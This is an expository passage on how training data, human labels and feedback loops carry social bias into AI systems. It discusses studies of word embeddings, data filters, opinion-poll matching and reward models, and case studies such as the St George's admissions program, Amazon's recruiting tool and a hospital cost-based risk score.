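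The researchers also simulated repeated retraining on existing datasets. Image classifiers were fairly stable, even though they always gave the most likely answer. A system that described what people in pictures were doing quickly became more gender-biased. Language models became more toxic and repetitive. This effect was much smaller when they picked words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most probable sequence.

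The proof assumes that the labels people add in each round are like those they gave at the start. These labels anchor the system, which is why the limit depends on m. But Glickman and Sharot's participants gave different answers after working with a biased network, so labels from people who use a system may not anchor it reliably. The same could happen on a social-media feed if people learned from likes to write angrier posts. Fresh human labels would then contain some of the system's bias, and the true limit would be higher than the formula gives. Developers could guard against this by collecting some labels from people who had not seen the system's output.

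A system can also hold people's values in place while the society around them changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. Each is a list of numbers. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random variation, the values change at each step according to two rules:

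V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t))

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The first rule moves the person's values towards the assistant's picture of them at a rate α, and towards what current conditions favour at a rate w. The second moves this picture towards the person's present values at a rate λ. The picture is always somewhat out of date because it averages over the past, so the assistant moves the person's values back towards what they used to be.

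If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person and the assistant eventually change at the same speed but stay behind. The assistant trails the person by v / λ. To keep moving at speed v, the person needs a pull from current conditions strong enough to overcome the assistant's backward pull, which requires a gap of

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).

Dividing this gap by v gives the number of steps the person is behind. With w at 0.05, the default in the researchers' simulations, the formula gives these results.

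| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind current conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

An influential assistant therefore does more harm when it is slow to update its picture of the user. In simulations where norms changed suddenly, people with strongly influential assistants also took longer to adapt, especially when the assistants learned slowly.

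The person may have no reason to suspect that the assistant is holding them back. The distance between the two, v / λ, does not depend on α, so the assistant seems to match the person's values equally well however far it is holding them back. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how closely it matches their values, so after a large shock they can go on relying on one whose values are as out of date as their own.

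In the model, success means keeping up with E, which is a substantial assumption. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim about which values people should hold, and they acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that reminded people of their older values might do them good.

The researchers also chose the value of α rather than estimating it from people's behaviour. Velez and colleagues found a small effect, which is a reason to doubt high values, but their chatbot occasionally argued against the user's view, whereas the modelled assistant constantly reinforces views the user has held before. A direct test would need assistants that reinforced people's earlier views for months while opinion around those people changed.

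## Studies that compare models with the populations behind their data

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model twice on data from different groups of people. Many instead measure the same thing in a finished model and in a human population, then check how closely the results match. The most informative comparison would be with the people who wrote the training text or rated the model's answers. Companies publish little about either group, so researchers usually compare the model with the general public.

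### Associations between words

The method is older than chatbots. In the 2010s, much language software relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector). A program computes these vectors from a large amount of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

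In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings to test for stereotypes. Their association score shows whether a word w is closer to the words on one list, A, or on another, B. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) gives the formula as

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over list A − average of cos(w, b) over list B.

Suppose A contains career words and B contains family words. If "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is 0.10. If "Amy" has averages of 0.22 and 0.28, its score is −0.06. The difference between the two scores is 0.16. The full test uses many male names and many female names, and takes the difference between the two groups' average scores. To see whether chance could explain the result, researchers shuffle the names between the two lists many times and count how often the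 difference is at least as large as the original.

The embeddings gave much the same results as the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's prejudices from how quickly they sort words into categories. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) recounts that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and that European names were closer to pleasant words than African names were. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that results like these were consistent across large text collections such as Wikipedia and Google News. The size of the effects is less reliable, because later researchers proved that the test used on embeddings systematically overestimates bias, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out.

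Caliskan and colleagues also took word embeddings trained on 840 billion words and checked the distances between women's names and occupations against American labour statistics, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men. In embeddings trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation in 2015 (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 46% of the variation in these scores. Occupations with similar numbers of men and women scored close to zero. Embeddings trained on American text from each decade between 1910 and 1990 showed a similar relationship. In every decade, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women.

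The scores could reflect who does each job or what people think about it. To separate the two, Garg and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores and employment for 41%. When the researchers used both together, only the ratings still helped to predict the scores. The crowd workers may not have been typical Americans, but the result makes sense because a program that learns from text learns about the workforce only through what people write about it.

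An association of this kind is not a norm. A journalist may mention women more often than men in articles about nurses without believing that nurses ought to be women, or that anyone expects them to be.

The associations also depend on when people wrote the text. In 1910 the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". The associations changed most sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, a shift that Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement.

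Researchers now give chatbots word-association tasks, but the answers depend partly on how the model produces them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models gave less stereotyped associations when they reasoned before answering. Their associations also moved closer to the answers they gave when asked openly about bias. The reasoning did not alter the training text, so association scores can change even when the data stays the same.

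### Whose writing counts as high quality

Much of the web is spam, repeated legal notices or pornography, so engineers decide which text a model learns from. For GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, OpenAI kept web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, as Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) explain in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Reddit users had upvoted the links to tell other readers what was worth their time, and OpenAI later used their votes as a measure of quality.

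Reddit's users differed from the general public. In 2016, 71% were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal, while 19% were conservative. Gururangan and colleagues also examined a public copy of the collection, since OpenAI never released the original. Just 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were British and American news organizations such as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

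For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of web pages from a "high quality" group made up of Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. It then favoured web pages that resembled the second group. The "high quality" label was a proxy, because it was based on where a text came from and nobody had judged how good the text was.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because a school's location can be matched with census data. The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality. The next table shows how each school's average varied with its surroundings, with the other factors held constant.

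| Difference between schools | Change in average quality score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 percentage points |
| 10 points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Typical home worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is fairly small, but they add up. Articles from a school in an entirely urban county are predicted to score about 12 points higher than those from a school in an entirely rural county, if the urban county's share of graduates is also 50 points higher and its homes are worth four times as much. All these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject could matter more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you"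 lowered the score by 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues found little agreement between the filter's scores and other measures of quality, so the higher scores of students at richer schools may not mean that they write better. The filter gave similar scores to news sites that fact-checkers considered reliable and to sites they considered unreliable. In an English exam for foreign students, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student had answered. It scored fan fiction higher than poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The filter had been trained only to recognize text that resembled its examples.

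The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text, so their study shows whose writing the filter favored but not how this changed what GPT-3 wrote. The filter also dates from 2020. The 2025 work on data selection that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* is about safety. In that work, removing harmful material before training made models less vulnerable to misuse.

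A safety filter can also affect whose writing a model learns from. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that discarding every page with a word on a banned list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Measuring how well a newer filter prevents misuse would not show whether it also removes more of this text.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Opinion polls make it possible to compare models with many groups at once, because pollsters have already asked the questions and recorded who gave which answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option, rather than a single answer, and compared it with the share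 of people who had chosen that option.

Many of the questions had options in a natural order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". An answer one step from a person's own is closer than an answer three steps away. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. If a question has N options, the score is

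1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1),

averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

To see how the score behaves, suppose 40% of the public chooses "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all".

| Model's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.73 |
| Always "a great deal" | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 0.33 |

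A model that always gives the public's most common answer scores lower than one that picks options at random. A model can therefore score high because it has learned what people think or merely because it is unsure, and it can score low because it is too certain.

All 60 demographic groups in the polls were closer in their opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the models, and some of the models that companies had trained on human feedback were further from the public than those with pretraining alone. One of OpenAI's feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a far more uniform view than real Democrats hold. When Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with each group's most common view instead of its full spread of views, they found a close match with liberals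 and moderates.

Differences between groups are more informative, because a model's uncertainty affects its scores for every group. The next table compares text-davinci-003 with davinci, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
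| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Davinci matched the two political groups about equally well and poorer people slightly better than richer ones. Text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals and, less strongly, towards richer people. This lean varied by subject, and on religion even this model was closest to conservatives. All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attended religious services.

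OpenAI had reported that the labellers for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues warn against attributing the change to the labellers, however, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the labellers behind its commercial models. The comparison suggests that the lean arose after pretraining, but at that stage OpenAI also chose the prompts and wrote the labellers' instructions, and either could have produced the lean.

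Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. The researchers asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. They tried three ways of wording the instruction and kept the best result for each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of most groups, but by similar amounts, so the models still matched the same groups worse than the rest.

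### What reward models keep from pretraining

These models date from 2022 or earlier. Later research has examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to a set of survey questions. Elle converted the scores into shares, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two answers, and compared these shares with the shares of people who gave each answer.

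How well a reward model matched people depended mainly on the model. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models were largely alike in which groups they matched better and worse. When groups were ranked by how well each model matched them on questions from the Pew polls, the average correlation between models was 0.67, and it was 0.91 for income groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

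That is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The two studies tested different systems with different measures, so neither refutes the other, but together they make it hard to argue that human feedback always pushes models towards the views of educated liberals.

The scores may not even represent opinions. In a separate test, Elle gave the reward models a sentence about a member of some group and three ways to continue it: a stereotype, its opposite, and a sentence on an unrelated subject. Three of the models showed no clear preference. If a reward model doesn't score "My dog wants a walk" clearly below a relevant continuation of a sentence about a man from the Middle East, its scores for answers about abortion or guns are weak evidence of anybody's views.

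Christian and colleagues asked where a reward model's preferences come from. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model to produce scores, so the reward model starts with what the language model has learned. The researchers compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used lists compiled by psychologists to compare two kinds of words. "Agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", are about individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", are about relationships. The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On average, the Gemma models' top ten answers included five communion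 words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

One developer trained Gemma and Llama versions of a reward model on the same people's choices. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

The same difference appeared in the underlying language models, both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

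To find out whether people's choices could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed. Using more comparisons helped, but which of two collections they came from made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close the gap between Llama and Gemma, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese model that leans further towards communion than Gemma does. Another team's reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method that may preserve more of the original model.

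These experiments are better evidence of cause than a model's match with a poll. They used the same comparisons and changed only the starting model, so the starting model must have caused the difference. Preference data can evidently shift the values a model learned in pretraining, but a few tens of thousands of comparisons may not shift them far enough, in which case whoever picks the starting model also chooses some of the final model's values.

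The experiments can't show whose writing made Llama favour freedom. Meta and Google chose different training text and built and trained their models differently, and Christian and colleagues did not test these differences separately. The main tests also used one-word answers, although earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns.

### Choices that labellers never get

Labellers can only choose between the answers they are shown, which a language model usually writes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this limits what a system can learn from labellers. Most of the researchers worked at Meta.

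The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. One was Llama's ordinary answer. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced.

The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. For example, a reply to someone who has suffered a loss could mention the support of their faith or say that healing takes time. The other scale runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers scored each person on each scale from 0 (always choosing the traditional or survival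 answer) to 1 (always choosing the secular or self-expression answer), leaving out the times the person chose Llama's ordinary answer.

People in every country differed widely, with most of them near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, let them answer freely, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored high on both secular and self-expression values. On at least one of the two scales, 59% of people preferred answers that were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model typically gave. This tendency in the models was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

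This makes it harder to correct the models with people's choices, because labellers can only choose among the answers a model writes. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues compare the labeller to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered only an apple or a banana.

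A simple change to the instructions did help. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether the change affected what a model could learn. They had GPT-4o act as a labeller that always preferred one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one, and trained Llama models on its choices. With answers written in the usual way, the trained models expressed the preferred value little more often than the original models did, winning about half of the comparisons between them, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied answers, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The labeller applied the same preference in each case, so the difference came from the answers it had to choose from.

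As the earlier voting rule example showed, the choice of answers to compare can change which one wins. Here that choice determined whether training could pick up a preference at all. A company could recruit a perfectly representative group of labellers and still learn almost nothing about their religious values if its engineers didn't include religious answers in the comparisons.

The researchers have published 233,319 comparisons they collected with the new method from 3,603 people in the five countries. The survey is limited because preferring a chatbot's religious answer is not quite the same as being religious, and because the researchers decided which answers counted as traditional. GPT-4o also misclassified between 9% and 20% of the answers they checked, depending on the language and the scale.

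### How far to trust a match

Every study of this kind assumes that the model's answers are stable enough to measure. Santurkar and colleagues changed the layout of their questions and the order of the options, and their results held. But Elle cites work in which language models gave inconsistent or invalid answers because of small changes in formatting, and Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences at all.

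Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in conversation. Developers encourage chatbots to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet some of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested declined to answer only 1% or 2% of the time. Those models might have been more evasive with a user who asked for their views on gun control. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting models answer freely, and the lean they found in English was broadly similar to the one in OpenAI's feedback-trained models. This is some reason to think the lean isn't just a product of the multiple-choice format, although the studies covered different models and values.

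A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps these two figures will still correctly predict that half of the whole population chooses A. A developer who checked only the overall figure would find no error, but every user who asked for their own group's view would get the wrong one.

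Studying smaller groups carries a different risk, because chance affects them more. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four fairly small Llama and Qwen models with people who had labelled offensive comments. The researchers focused on "ghost predictions", where a model gave a comment a label that none of the comment's human labellers had chosen. They used these cases to profile each model and measured how similar its profile was to each labeller's.

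For each of ten groups, defined by age, gender and region, Lai and colleagues then calculated what share of its members were among the quarter of labellers most similar to the model. If group membership made no difference, the share would be about 25%. When they built the models' profiles from three other collections of comments, the share was always lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, at about 21.5%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at about 29%. They call the pattern robust because it was nearly the same for all four models.

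The pattern is less certain than it looks. There were 169 men in the Sub-Saharan African group, so 21.5% is about 36 of them, when the average would be 42. More than a quarter of the time, a random selection of 169 labellers would differ from the average by at least that much. Repeating the comparison with four models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the labellers were the same people each time. The models may also agree partly because the method reduces each one to three numbers. On one collection, two models from different companies produced identical figures for all ten groups. When the researchers built the profiles from the comments that these labellers had judged, the models no longer agreed. The Sub-Saharan African men were still the lowest group for two models, at 13% and 18%, but their figures for the other two were 24% and 27%. Chance is unlikely to explain a figure as low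 as 13%, but the four models did not all show a gap that large.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining text contains too few Sub-Saharan African views about what is offensive. That may well be true of web text, but they did not examine the pretraining text or compare models trained on different amounts of it. The four models had also been trained to follow instructions, and a gap could have arisen at that stage. Christian and colleagues could trace the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" back to pretraining because they also tested the models from before instruction training.

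## Case studies of classifiers used on people

Researchers who study a single system can trace its decisions about particular people back to the labels behind them. The six cases below span about forty years. One is a system fitted by hand, four are systems that learned from data, and the last is a collection of pictures that other systems learned from.

| Case | What the system predicted | Who or what supplied the answers | Type |
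|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school admissions, from 1979 | Which applicants staff would pick for interview | Staff's past selections | Fitted by hand |
| Amazon's recruiting tool, from 2014 | Which job applicants were promising | Ten years of résumés | Learned |
| Extra care for the seriously ill, studied in 2019 | Next year's medical costs | Insurance claims | Learned |
| Knee X-rays, studied in 2021 | How much a knee hurts | Patients' own reports | Learned, for research only |
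| Child-welfare screening, from 2016 | Whether a court would remove a child from home | Investigators and courts | Learned |
| ImageNet's "person" categories, from 2009 | What kind of person a picture shows | Crowd workers, using a list of nouns | Training data |

### Copying past selections

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose which of them to interview, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes how he did it. He analysed how the selection panel graded applicants, then modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

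Franglen did the fitting himself, where a learning program would now do it, but he too aimed to reproduce people's decisions as closely as possible. The panel had been marking down women and applicants from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias.

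The gradings alone can't show whether the panel was following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because they don't record what its members expected of each other. But there is some evidence of approval. Joe Collier, who taught at the school and exposed the program, writes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, warned that the program discriminated, and a manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

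Two years later Collier walked past an open door while Evans was using the program. Collier asked Evans to enter the same applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score changed from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied that it "used to be worse".

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so this equals roughly 12% of the interview places. The school accepted the findings and changed its admissions procedures, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). It also offered places to three people it had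 previously rejected. The commission recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what such a program contains.

The program made the discrimination much easier to prove because, unlike the panel, it could grade the same applicant again as a person of another sex and race. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison worrying because of what it suggested about the other schools.

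Amazon began work on a learned version of the same idea in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people who knew the project. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, and used them to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

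Dastin attributes the penalty to a mostly male pool of past applicants. Whether that explains it depends on what counted as success in training the models, which Dastin doesn't specify. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and Amazon hired a tenth of each. The word "women's" would not help predict who got hired, so a model trained to predict hiring shouldn't learn to penalize it. If Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, the model could learn the penalty, and the bias would come from recruiters' decisions. If the models were instead designed to favor résumés that resembled those of past applicants, the shortage of women would be enough to produce the penalty, and the fault would lie with the engineers who chose that objective.

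The engineers made the models ignore the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that the models would not rely on substitutes. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

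The case is often cited in discussions of automated hiring, but its models worked by recognizing some 50,000 terms from old résumés, so their failure is weak evidence about hiring software built on the language models of 2026.

### Spending in place of illness

American health systems offer some patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who should get it. Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues published the best-known study of such a score in *Science* in 2019. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

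The commercial algorithm in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's costs the next year. At the hospital studied, patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of extra help. Doctors received information about those in the top 45% and considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. But the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

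The score could predict costs accurately and still misjudge illness because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave little time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. This spending gap could skew the score even if no one at the software company thought that Black patients deserved less care.

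To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and procedure. They changed only what each model had to predict.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% accounted for | Share of all chronic conditions that the top 3% accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
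| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. The three models performed similarly on the usual measures of accuracy, so an engineer who compared only those measures would have had little reason to worry about the choice.

A more widely quoted increase in the Black share of selected patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the patients whom the original algorithm had selected and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until patients of both races at the margin were equally ill. The increase came from removing the gap by hand, and no new label achieved it.

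Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the rest of the model but used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

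A count of chronic conditions includes only the illnesses that health institutions have recorded, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed ones. If Black patients have less access to care, the corrected label probably understates their needs too. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

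*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the same problem, focusing on how the risk factors used as inputs affect which patients a model identifies. For example, people who live far from a clinic get less care, so distance might help a model predict a patient's spending but reveal little about how ill the patient is. If spending is the label, adding distance could improve the model's measured accuracy while making it worse at finding sick people.

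### Patients' pain in place of doctors' grades

Changing the label in the hospital study meant replacing one official record with another. In 2021, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three other researchers published a study that used patients' own reports instead.

The study was about osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists usually grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from research done decades ago on white British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Doctors could conclude that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, and offer painkillers or psychological help rather than surgery.

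The researchers used data on 4,172 Americans who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients', a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Taking the radiologists' grades into account reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. Among 1,295 patients held back for testing, taking the network's predictions into account reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43% of it.

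The X-rays provided a check on patients' reports because the network could learn only from causes of pain that were visible in the images. A stressful job, for example, may make a knee hurt more, but it doesn't show up on an X-ray. The network might still have inferred a patient's race from the X-ray and used that to predict pain. The researchers tested for this and found that its predictions matched reported pain better than the grades did, even among patients of the same race.

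The network's performance also depended on whose testimony it learned from. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained an average of 4.9 times as much as the grades.

This study tests the label less directly than the hospital study, because it mainly compares a radiologist's judgment with a network's. The network kept its advantage when its predictions were sorted into five groups matched in size to the radiologists' grades, so finer distinctions than a five-grade scale allows could explain at most part of that advantage.

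In a simulation, using the network's measure of severity doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test the network in a clinic or find out which features of the knee it was responding to. It explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt the medical standard. A network trained to copy the radiologists would have counted as accurate when it missed the same physical damage they missed. The patients' reports shaped the model and exposed the problem only because researchers with access to the data decided to treat those reports as the right answer, a decision the patients had no authority to make.

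### Calls about children

Testimony can also work against the people it describes. American child-protection agencies depend on reports from teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its child protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 since August 2016. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if staff investigate a report about the child (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). For the highest scores, the software recommends an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

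Investigators and courts therefore supply the label. Callers affect the score through the model's inputs, which include earlier reports about the family, along with jail, court and birth records. The model does not use race. The reports that the tool covers mostly allege neglect, and the next table shows who made them between 2010 and 2019.

| Source of the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Agencies | 22% |
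| Family members | 17% |
| Schools | 13% |
| Anonymous callers | 13% |
| Police and others in law enforcement | 12% |
| Medical staff | 9% |
| Therapists | 8% |
| Others in the community | 5% |

Much of the racial disparity existed before hotline staff made any decisions. About half of the reports involved a Black child, although only about 13% of the county's population is Black. Before the county introduced the tool, staff added to the disparity because they were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child.

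Researchers disagree about how much of the racial disparity comes from biased reporting. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was white. They also cite evidence of real differences in risk, which they consider a likely primary cause. Poverty makes maltreatment more likely, and some studies find that racial gaps shrink or reverse after adjusting for income. Nationally, the racial gap in confirmed abuse is similar to the gaps in infant deaths and premature births, which don't depend on whether someone reports a family.

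As in the earlier example of two police districts, the reports alone can't establish how much of the difference between groups is real. Health statistics could help as outside evidence, but they are indirect. Two groups could differ in both infant mortality and maltreatment while callers exaggerated the difference in maltreatment. Poor families may also be reported more because they have more contact with agencies that make reports.

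*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 200,000 reports from Michigan to examine what happens after someone calls a child-welfare hotline. Reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners, who are hotline employees, accounted for up to 19% of that gap and investigators for the rest. The study shows that officials treat similar cases differently, but it does not establish how much callers contribute.

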